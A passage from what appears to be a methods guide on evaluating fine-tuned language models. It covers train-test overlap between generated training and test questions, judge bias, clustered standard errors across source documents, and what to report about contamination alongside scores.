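Documents from different publishers can still share text. For example, two machine makers may buy the same coolant pump and both copy the supplier's instructions. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. All the duplicates were harmless text, such as common instructions and email headers.

The team should therefore search both the documents and the finished questions for overlap, as it would after a source-level split. If it finds any, it should delete the overlapping training items rather than the test questions where possible.

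Shared subjects require more judgement. If both companies use the same model of pump, questions about it can test whether the fine-tuned model can read another company's manuals, but not whether it can handle unfamiliar equipment.

### Writing and checking the questions

If the claim is about technicians' questions, technicians should ideally write the test. A second generator, like the one Lenin and colleagues used, costs less but may still choose facts similar to those the first generator chose.

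The test should contain the same mix of question types as the team's other test sets. For the manuals, this means similar shares of questions about numbers, procedures and comparisons, with answers of similar length. Question length also matters, because Majurski and Matuszek found that models tended to do better on generated questions than on human-written ones when the generated questions were very long, probably because the extra detail hinted at the answer. For example, a question that gives the pump's position, purpose and part number may help the model find the sentence that contains the answer.

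Some questions will have a wrong answer or none at all. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 questions that a language model had written from textbooks. The question and answer were fully correct for 111, and the text fully supported 104. Most of the unsupported items either contained correct information from outside the text or referred to the text as if the reader could see it. If 7.5% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model will score only about 92.5%.

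Having people answer the questions without seeing the reference answers catches many of these errors. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, collected three answers to each question and kept the question only if at least two answers agreed.

A team may want to keep some unanswerable questions to test whether a model responds that the answer is missing. In RepLiQA, the question writers saw only an automatic summary of each article, so about a fifth of their questions had no answer in the full text. If the training items included no such questions, the team should report scores on unanswerable questions separately, because they test a skill that the fine-tuning did not cover.

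### Can generated questions replace human ones?

The evidence is mixed, and it depends on whether a team wants to rank models or estimate how often a model will be right.

Majurski and Matuszek took passages from 12 existing question sets, had language models write new questions about them, and compared models' scores on the new questions with their scores on the human-written ones. The tested models answered without seeing the passages. With multiple-choice questions written by a group of five models, the generated and human-written tests ranked 13 tested models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Accuracy agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.74. For open-ended questions, the rank correlation was only 0.61.

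The choice of generator made a big difference. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such easy multiple-choice questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%. A language model had also reworded most of the human-written questions and generated the wrong options, which may have made the two tests more alike.

Gill and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of DROP, a reading test that requires reasoning about quantities, and CondaQA, a reading test about negation. After they had revised the prompts several times, about 89% of the generated DROP questions and 73% of the generated CondaQA questions followed the original guidelines. Researchers who compared the questions side by side preferred the generated ones slightly more often than the human-written ones.

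Most models nevertheless scored higher on the generated tests. On DROP, the five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions, and their ranking stayed the same. On CondaQA, GPT-4o ranked last on the human questions but first on the generated ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored about the same on both sets of CondaQA questions, but did worse on the generated set when it had to answer the same question correctly for several edited versions of a passage. The samples were small, so chance may explain some of the changes in ranking. But the study shows that a generated question can be valid and look good to experts but still be easier than one written by a person.

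SHELF supports the same distinction between ranking and accuracy, although it tests classification rather than question answering. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models by how well they identified the subjects of the generated documents. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ranking on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, and 0.77 with the ranking on real library catalogue records.

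The scores themselves fell when the test documents came from a different source. A simple word-based classifier trained on SHELF scored 0.88 on other SHELF documents, 0.41 on the catalogue records and 0.32 on the book passages. Machine-written text can't be the only reason for the drop, because a classifier trained on the book passages scored 0.51 on other book passages but 0.21 on the catalogue records, and people wrote both.

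SHELF was easier partly because 19.1% of its documents contained the name of their own subject class in the first 200 words, compared with 6.1% of the book passages. Deleting the words that matched the labels lowered the average score by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 points on the book passages, but barely changed the ranking.

None of these studies compared a base model with a version fine-tuned on generated questions, which is the comparison a team with generated training data needs. A generated test is especially likely to mislead in that comparison, because only one of the two models was trained on generated questions. In the electrocardiography study, for example, the larger model's gain did not carry over to the cardiologist's questions. A team should therefore have people write at least some of the test questions and report the score on those questions separately.

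### Choosing a judge

A language model that grades answers may favour a model trained on the grader's own output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies in pairs on two public sets of open-ended questions.

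The team measured how much more often a judge preferred its own student than the other student's teacher did. Write WR(i, j) for the share of comparisons that student i wins according to judge j. The bias towards student i is:

(WR(i, i) − average) / average

The average is the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j), and the final score is the mean of the two students' scores. If each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, the final score would be 24%.

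The score was 23.6% for copies of Mistral 7B trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the generators, and to 2.8% when the judges came from an older series by the same company. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was about zero, so the bias did not appear everywhere.

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so they were probably responding to style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for one pair of generators fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

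The risk of a biased judge is smaller for short factual answers. Li and colleagues found the least bias on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems. Bommarito likewise found no consistent advantage when language models classified documents written by models from their own family. A judge has much less room for favouritism when it only has to check for "24 newton metres" than when it grades an explanation of how to replace a pump.

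The safest judge is a model from a company that made neither generator. The team should also have people grade a sample of answers from the base model and the fine-tuned model without knowing which model wrote each answer. If the judge gives higher scores than the human graders to the fine-tuned model only, the measured improvement is too large.

### Freezing the set

Before training starts, the team should finalize the documents, questions, reference answers, judge and grading prompt, and store a hash of the files. It should not use the test set to choose training settings or checkpoints. If someone later finds a faulty question, the team should correct it and regrade every model.

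Testing a model over the internet also sends the questions to its provider. For this reason, Monteiro and colleagues treated the first part of RepLiQA as potentially leaked. Zhang and colleagues thought providers were unlikely to train on such data, but held back a few finished problems from GSM1k in case the dataset leaked.

### Is the new material just harder?

The main objection to a separate corpus is that a lower score may only mean that its questions are harder or its documents are more difficult to read. The team can check this by giving the base model the same tests.

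Suppose the team withholds 40 of its manuals and fine-tunes a model on 80% of the items from the other 160. It then has three test sets, made up of the remaining items from those 160 manuals, items from the 40 withheld manuals, and items from another company's manuals. Both models receive the relevant passage with each question. These are invented results:

| Test set | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Gain |
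|---|---|---|---|
| Item-level split | 40% | 78% | 38 points |
| Withheld documents | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| Separate corpus | 38% | 52% | 14 points |

The gain is 38 points on the item-level split, 18 on the withheld documents, and 14 on the separate corpus of another company's manuals. About 20 points of the first gain are therefore associated with overlap, and another 4 with the change of source.

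Now suppose that on the separate corpus the base model had scored 20% and the fine-tuned model 38%. The fine-tuned model's score would be 20 points lower than on the withheld documents, but its gain over the base model would be the same 18 points, so harder material would explain the whole drop.

Like the plot of accuracy by similarity, this method assumes that difficulty affects both models equally, an assumption that fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If the base model had scored 70% on the item-level split, fine-tuning could have added at most 30 points, which would have hidden part of the effect of overlap. As a check, the team can calculate the share of the base model's errors that fine-tuning removed. Here the shares are 63%, 30% and 23%, so the order is the same.

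The comparison also assumes that the base model is equally familiar with all three sets of documents from pretraining, and that the judge scores both models by the same standard on each set. If the judge favours the fine-tuned model's style equally on all three sets, every gain is too large, but the differences between the gains are still 20 and 4 points.

Some of the 14 points may come from practice with the task format. The team could measure this effect by adding a baseline fine-tuned on items from unrelated documents.

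The smallest difference, 4 points, is the one that could most easily be due to chance. Suppose each set has 400 questions, and fine-tuning turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right on 30% of the questions in the last two sets. The standard error of the difference would then be about 3.7 points, even if every question were independent. The team could be confident that overlap had raised the score, but not that changing the source had lowered it.

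## How many sources does a test set need, and what should be reported with the score?

Even in a test set made from withheld manuals, questions about the same manual are related. If a model misreads one manual's torque tables, for example, it will probably get several of that manual's ten questions wrong. The team therefore learns less from the 400 questions about 40 withheld manuals than it would from 400 questions about 400 different manuals.

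Related test items cause a separate problem from inflation. If the team could repeat its test many times, with 40 new manuals each time, overlap with the training set would make the scores too high on average. Related items would not change the average, but the scores would vary more between repetitions than they would with the same number of unrelated items, so any single score would be less precise.

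### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between a model's scores on two items from the same source. At ρ = 0, those scores are no more alike than scores on items from different sources, and at ρ = 1, the model gets either all of a source's items right or all of them wrong. Suppose a model answers 70% of items correctly and ρ is 0.2. Its chance of getting an item right is then 76% if it got another item from the same source right, and 56% if it got that other item wrong.

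Let σ² be the variance of the score on one item. The total score on m unrelated items has a variance of mσ². With m siblings, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds another ρσ², so the variance is larger by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and economists call it the Moulton factor (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*). This simple form assumes that every source has the same number of items.

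With ten items per manual and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 400 items give about as much precision as 143 unrelated ones. At 70% accuracy, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) rises from 2.3 to 3.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval widens from about ±4.5 to ±7.5 points.

### How strong is the clustering in practice?

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Guang Qiu measured the effect on the GSM-Symbolic templates, which each produce many variants of one problem. A small mathematics model attempted each problem 64 times. Qiu then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from these problems, keeping the mix of difficulty the same and changing only the number of templates.

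| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

The true value here is the model's score on the whole pool. The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, because their formula uses the number of problems but not the number of templates. With ten templates, about half of these intervals did not contain the true value.

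A model that could solve one variant could usually solve the others, and ρ was about 0.74. With that value, the design effect formula predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large with ten templates as with 100, but it was 3.5 times as large. The difference arose because the tests with 100 templates used a large share of the 250 available, so their scores varied less than if the templates had been drawn from an unlimited supply.

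Clustering was much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu analysed the published results of 129 systems and found that, for the median system, differences between projects accounted for only 3.4% of the variance. The standard deviation of the score was 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two projects. Adjusting for task difficulty reduced the median ρ to 0.012.

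Variants of a template differ mainly in their names and numbers, while tasks from one software project can involve quite different faults. Questions about one manual probably fall in between. Semantic duplicates within the test set would raise ρ, so a team should also compare its test items with one another.

Using few sources can shift the score as well as increase its uncertainty. Qiu gave each eligible software project the same chance of selection, although some have far more tasks than others. The average score was 3 to 4 points lower than on the full benchmark.

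To test whether a team could predict these effects in advance, Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot sample and checked the predictions on held-out problems. The first split left some original questions in both the pilot and the held-out set. Correcting this barely changed the results for single attempts, but for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, the estimate of ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.28. With ten templates, intervals adjusted with the new estimate contained the true value 76% of the time, down from 80%. The leak may have made the method look slightly better than it was, but the new pilot also had fewer distinct questions, which could explain part of the change.

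### Clustered standard errors

A team can also estimate the uncertainty from its own test results, without choosing a value for ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for tests with several questions about one passage. Write sᵢ꜀ for the score on item i from source c, and s̄ for the mean score over all n items. The clustered standard error is:

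SE = (1/n) √( Σ꜀ ( Σᵢ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄) )² )

For each manual, the team compares the number of correct answers with the number expected at the overall accuracy, and squares the difference. At 70% accuracy, a manual with ten questions should have seven right answers, so one with nine contributes 4 to the sum and one with four contributes 9. If the 40 contributions add up to 235, the standard error is √235/400, or 3.8 points. If the items were unrelated, the sum would be about 84 and the standard error 2.3 points.

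Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three existing tests, none of them generated from a company's documents. The last column is an estimate of ρ from the design effect formula, assuming all sources in a test are the same size.

| Test | Items per source | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | About 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 0.5 |
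| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 0.3 |
| RACE-H (reading) | About 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 0.1 |

To compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, the team should subtract the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's score on each question and apply the formula to the differences. This removes variation that affects both models equally, such as lower scores on questions from a difficult manual. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that supports such comparisons, including with clustered standard errors.

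### Why the method fails with few sources

Clustered standard errors estimate how much results vary between sources, so they need enough sources to measure that variation. With one source, the deviations from the mean add up to zero, and the formula gives a standard error of zero. With two sources of equal size, the formula's variance estimate is on average only half the true variance, because it measures deviations from a mean calculated from the same two sources.

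MacKinnon and colleagues explain that the usual theory assumes many clusters, and that results can also be unreliable when a few clusters are much larger than the rest. One common adjustment replaces 1.96, the usual multiplier for the standard error, with a larger value from the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of sources. The multiplier is 2.02 for 40 manuals but 3.18 for four. MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which typically creates many artificial datasets by reversing the sign of all deviations in randomly chosen clusters.

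Experiments by Qiu show that a related method, which resamples whole sources, becomes unreliable when there are few of them. On GSM-Symbolic, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 91% with eight projects, 53% with two and 0% with one. By these figures, 40 manuals should be nearly enough for a clustered interval, but four would be far too few.

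Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also found that clustered intervals were too narrow in simulated tests of up to 100 questions. Intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own accuracy had close to the right coverage. This comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian model, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model. In other simulations, where its assumptions about overall accuracy were wrong, the Bayesian model still generally did at least as well as the standard intervals.

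Another remedy is to take ρ from a different test with more sources and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. In Qiu's concentrated tests, this brought coverage for single attempts to between 93% and 98%. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources, because estimates from pilots with fewer were much less reliable. The value of ρ may also differ between models, so a team shouldn't assume it is the same for its base and fine-tuned models.

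### More documents or more questions?

For G sources with m items each and an accuracy of p, the design effect gives:

SE² = (p(1 − p)/G) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

More items per source shrink only the second term in the last bracket, while more sources shrink the whole expression. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, the standard errors are:

| Manuals | Items per manual | Total items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
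| 10 | 40 | 400 | 6.8 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 3.8 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 3.5 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 3.1 points |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 2.7 points |

Doubling the number of questions about the same 40 manuals reduces the standard error by only 0.3 points, while spreading the original 400 questions over 80 manuals reduces it by 0.7. Even an unlimited number of questions about 40 manuals would leave a standard error of 3.2 points, the same as for 200 unrelated questions.

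By the formula, the team would need about 90 manuals with ten questions each for an interval of ±5 points, and at least 65 manuals no matter how many questions it wrote on each. Detecting small differences between models takes more manuals. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. If the design effect for the difference were also 2.8, the team would need about 2,700 questions on 270 manuals, which is more manuals than the company has.

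Each manual added to the test set leaves one fewer for training, and a manual from another company may be hard to obtain. If adding a manual costs k times as much as adding a question, the most precise test for a fixed budget has about √(k(1 − ρ)/ρ) questions per manual. With ρ = 0.2, that is ten questions per manual if a manual costs 25 times as much as a question, and four if it costs four times as much.

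All of this assumes that the claim is about manuals beyond those in the test. If the claim is only that the model has learned these 200 manuals, and the test covers all 200, the choice of manuals adds no uncertainty, so a clustered interval would usually be too wide.

### What developers have disclosed about overlap

A confidence interval does not show whether train-test overlap has inflated a score. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should publish overlap figures with their scores, just as statisticians publish confidence intervals. They examined 30 models with published results on public tests. Developers had released the training data for four of the models, an adequate overlap analysis for five, and neither for the other 21.

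Later audits found little sign that reporting had generally improved. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed overlap between training data and tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) covered 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that only three reported any testing for contamination.

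*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) found that none of 41 model entries met its criterion for reporting overlap. This doesn't mean that practice got worse after 2024, because many of the models were older than that and the criterion was stricter. Figures that covered only some of the tests didn't count, and releasing the training data was not enough by itself.

Some developers publish partial analyses. According to *Section 6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company checked whether its SWE-bench results held up under increasingly strict filters for memorised answers. The company left out another benchmark because it could not resolve concerns about contamination.

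These audits mostly concern pretraining data and public benchmarks. A team that generates its own items can report much more.

### What to report with the score

The table lists what a team should state, with invented examples for a model tested on the 40 withheld manuals.

| What to state | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target claim | The model can answer questions about this company's new manuals when given the relevant passage | Readers need it to judge whether the test questions are suitable |
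| Unit of splitting | Manuals, with all editions of one manual together | Readers can work out what the training and test sets may still share |
| Numbers of sources and items | 40 manuals, 400 items | The number of items alone exaggerates the precision |
| Generator and judge | Names and versions of both models, with their prompts | A shared style or a related judge can raise the score |
| Overlap audit | Embedding search and a judge model, which found 45 of 50 planted paraphrases | A search that finds no overlap means little if it usually misses paraphrases |
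| Base-model score | 52% on the same items | The fine-tuned score includes what the model could already do |
| Results by similarity | Accuracy and number of items in each similarity band | A high score may depend on the items closest to the training set |
| Source-clustered interval | 70%, with a 95% interval from 62% to 78% | The score would change with a different set of manuals |

The detection rate in the fifth row matters because an audit can miss most of the effect of contamination. *CleanScore* (2026), which recommends stating this rate, deliberately contaminated four models with test items. Scores rose by 0.252 on the wording used in training and by 0.192 on unseen paraphrases. An audit based only on the drop in score on reworded questions would have detected only the difference, about a quarter of the gain.

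Splitting the results by overlap is useful even when the groups aren't strictly comparable. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) does this for 27 releases of fine-tuned models. Their average gain over a common baseline was 6.9 points on seven benchmarks that shared a lot of text with a public training corpus, and 5.0 points on the others. The two groups also differ in other ways, so overlap may not explain the whole difference, but the split shows that most of the gain remains on the benchmarks with less overlap.

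Each group of test items also needs to be large enough to give a precise score. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) recommends separate scores for contaminated and clean test items, but its own decontaminated test set has only 34 samples. A score on so few samples would be very imprecise even if they were all unrelated to each other.

Some teams won't be able to fill in every row. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, propose a disclosure form that allows "unknown" as an answer. They also treat training on a test's source documents as a separate kind of contamination, one that keeping the questions private does not prevent. A team that bought its test items from a supplier may have no record of the source documents. It should write "unknown" rather than leave the row blank, because readers could take a blank to mean that the team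 had checked and found no overlap.
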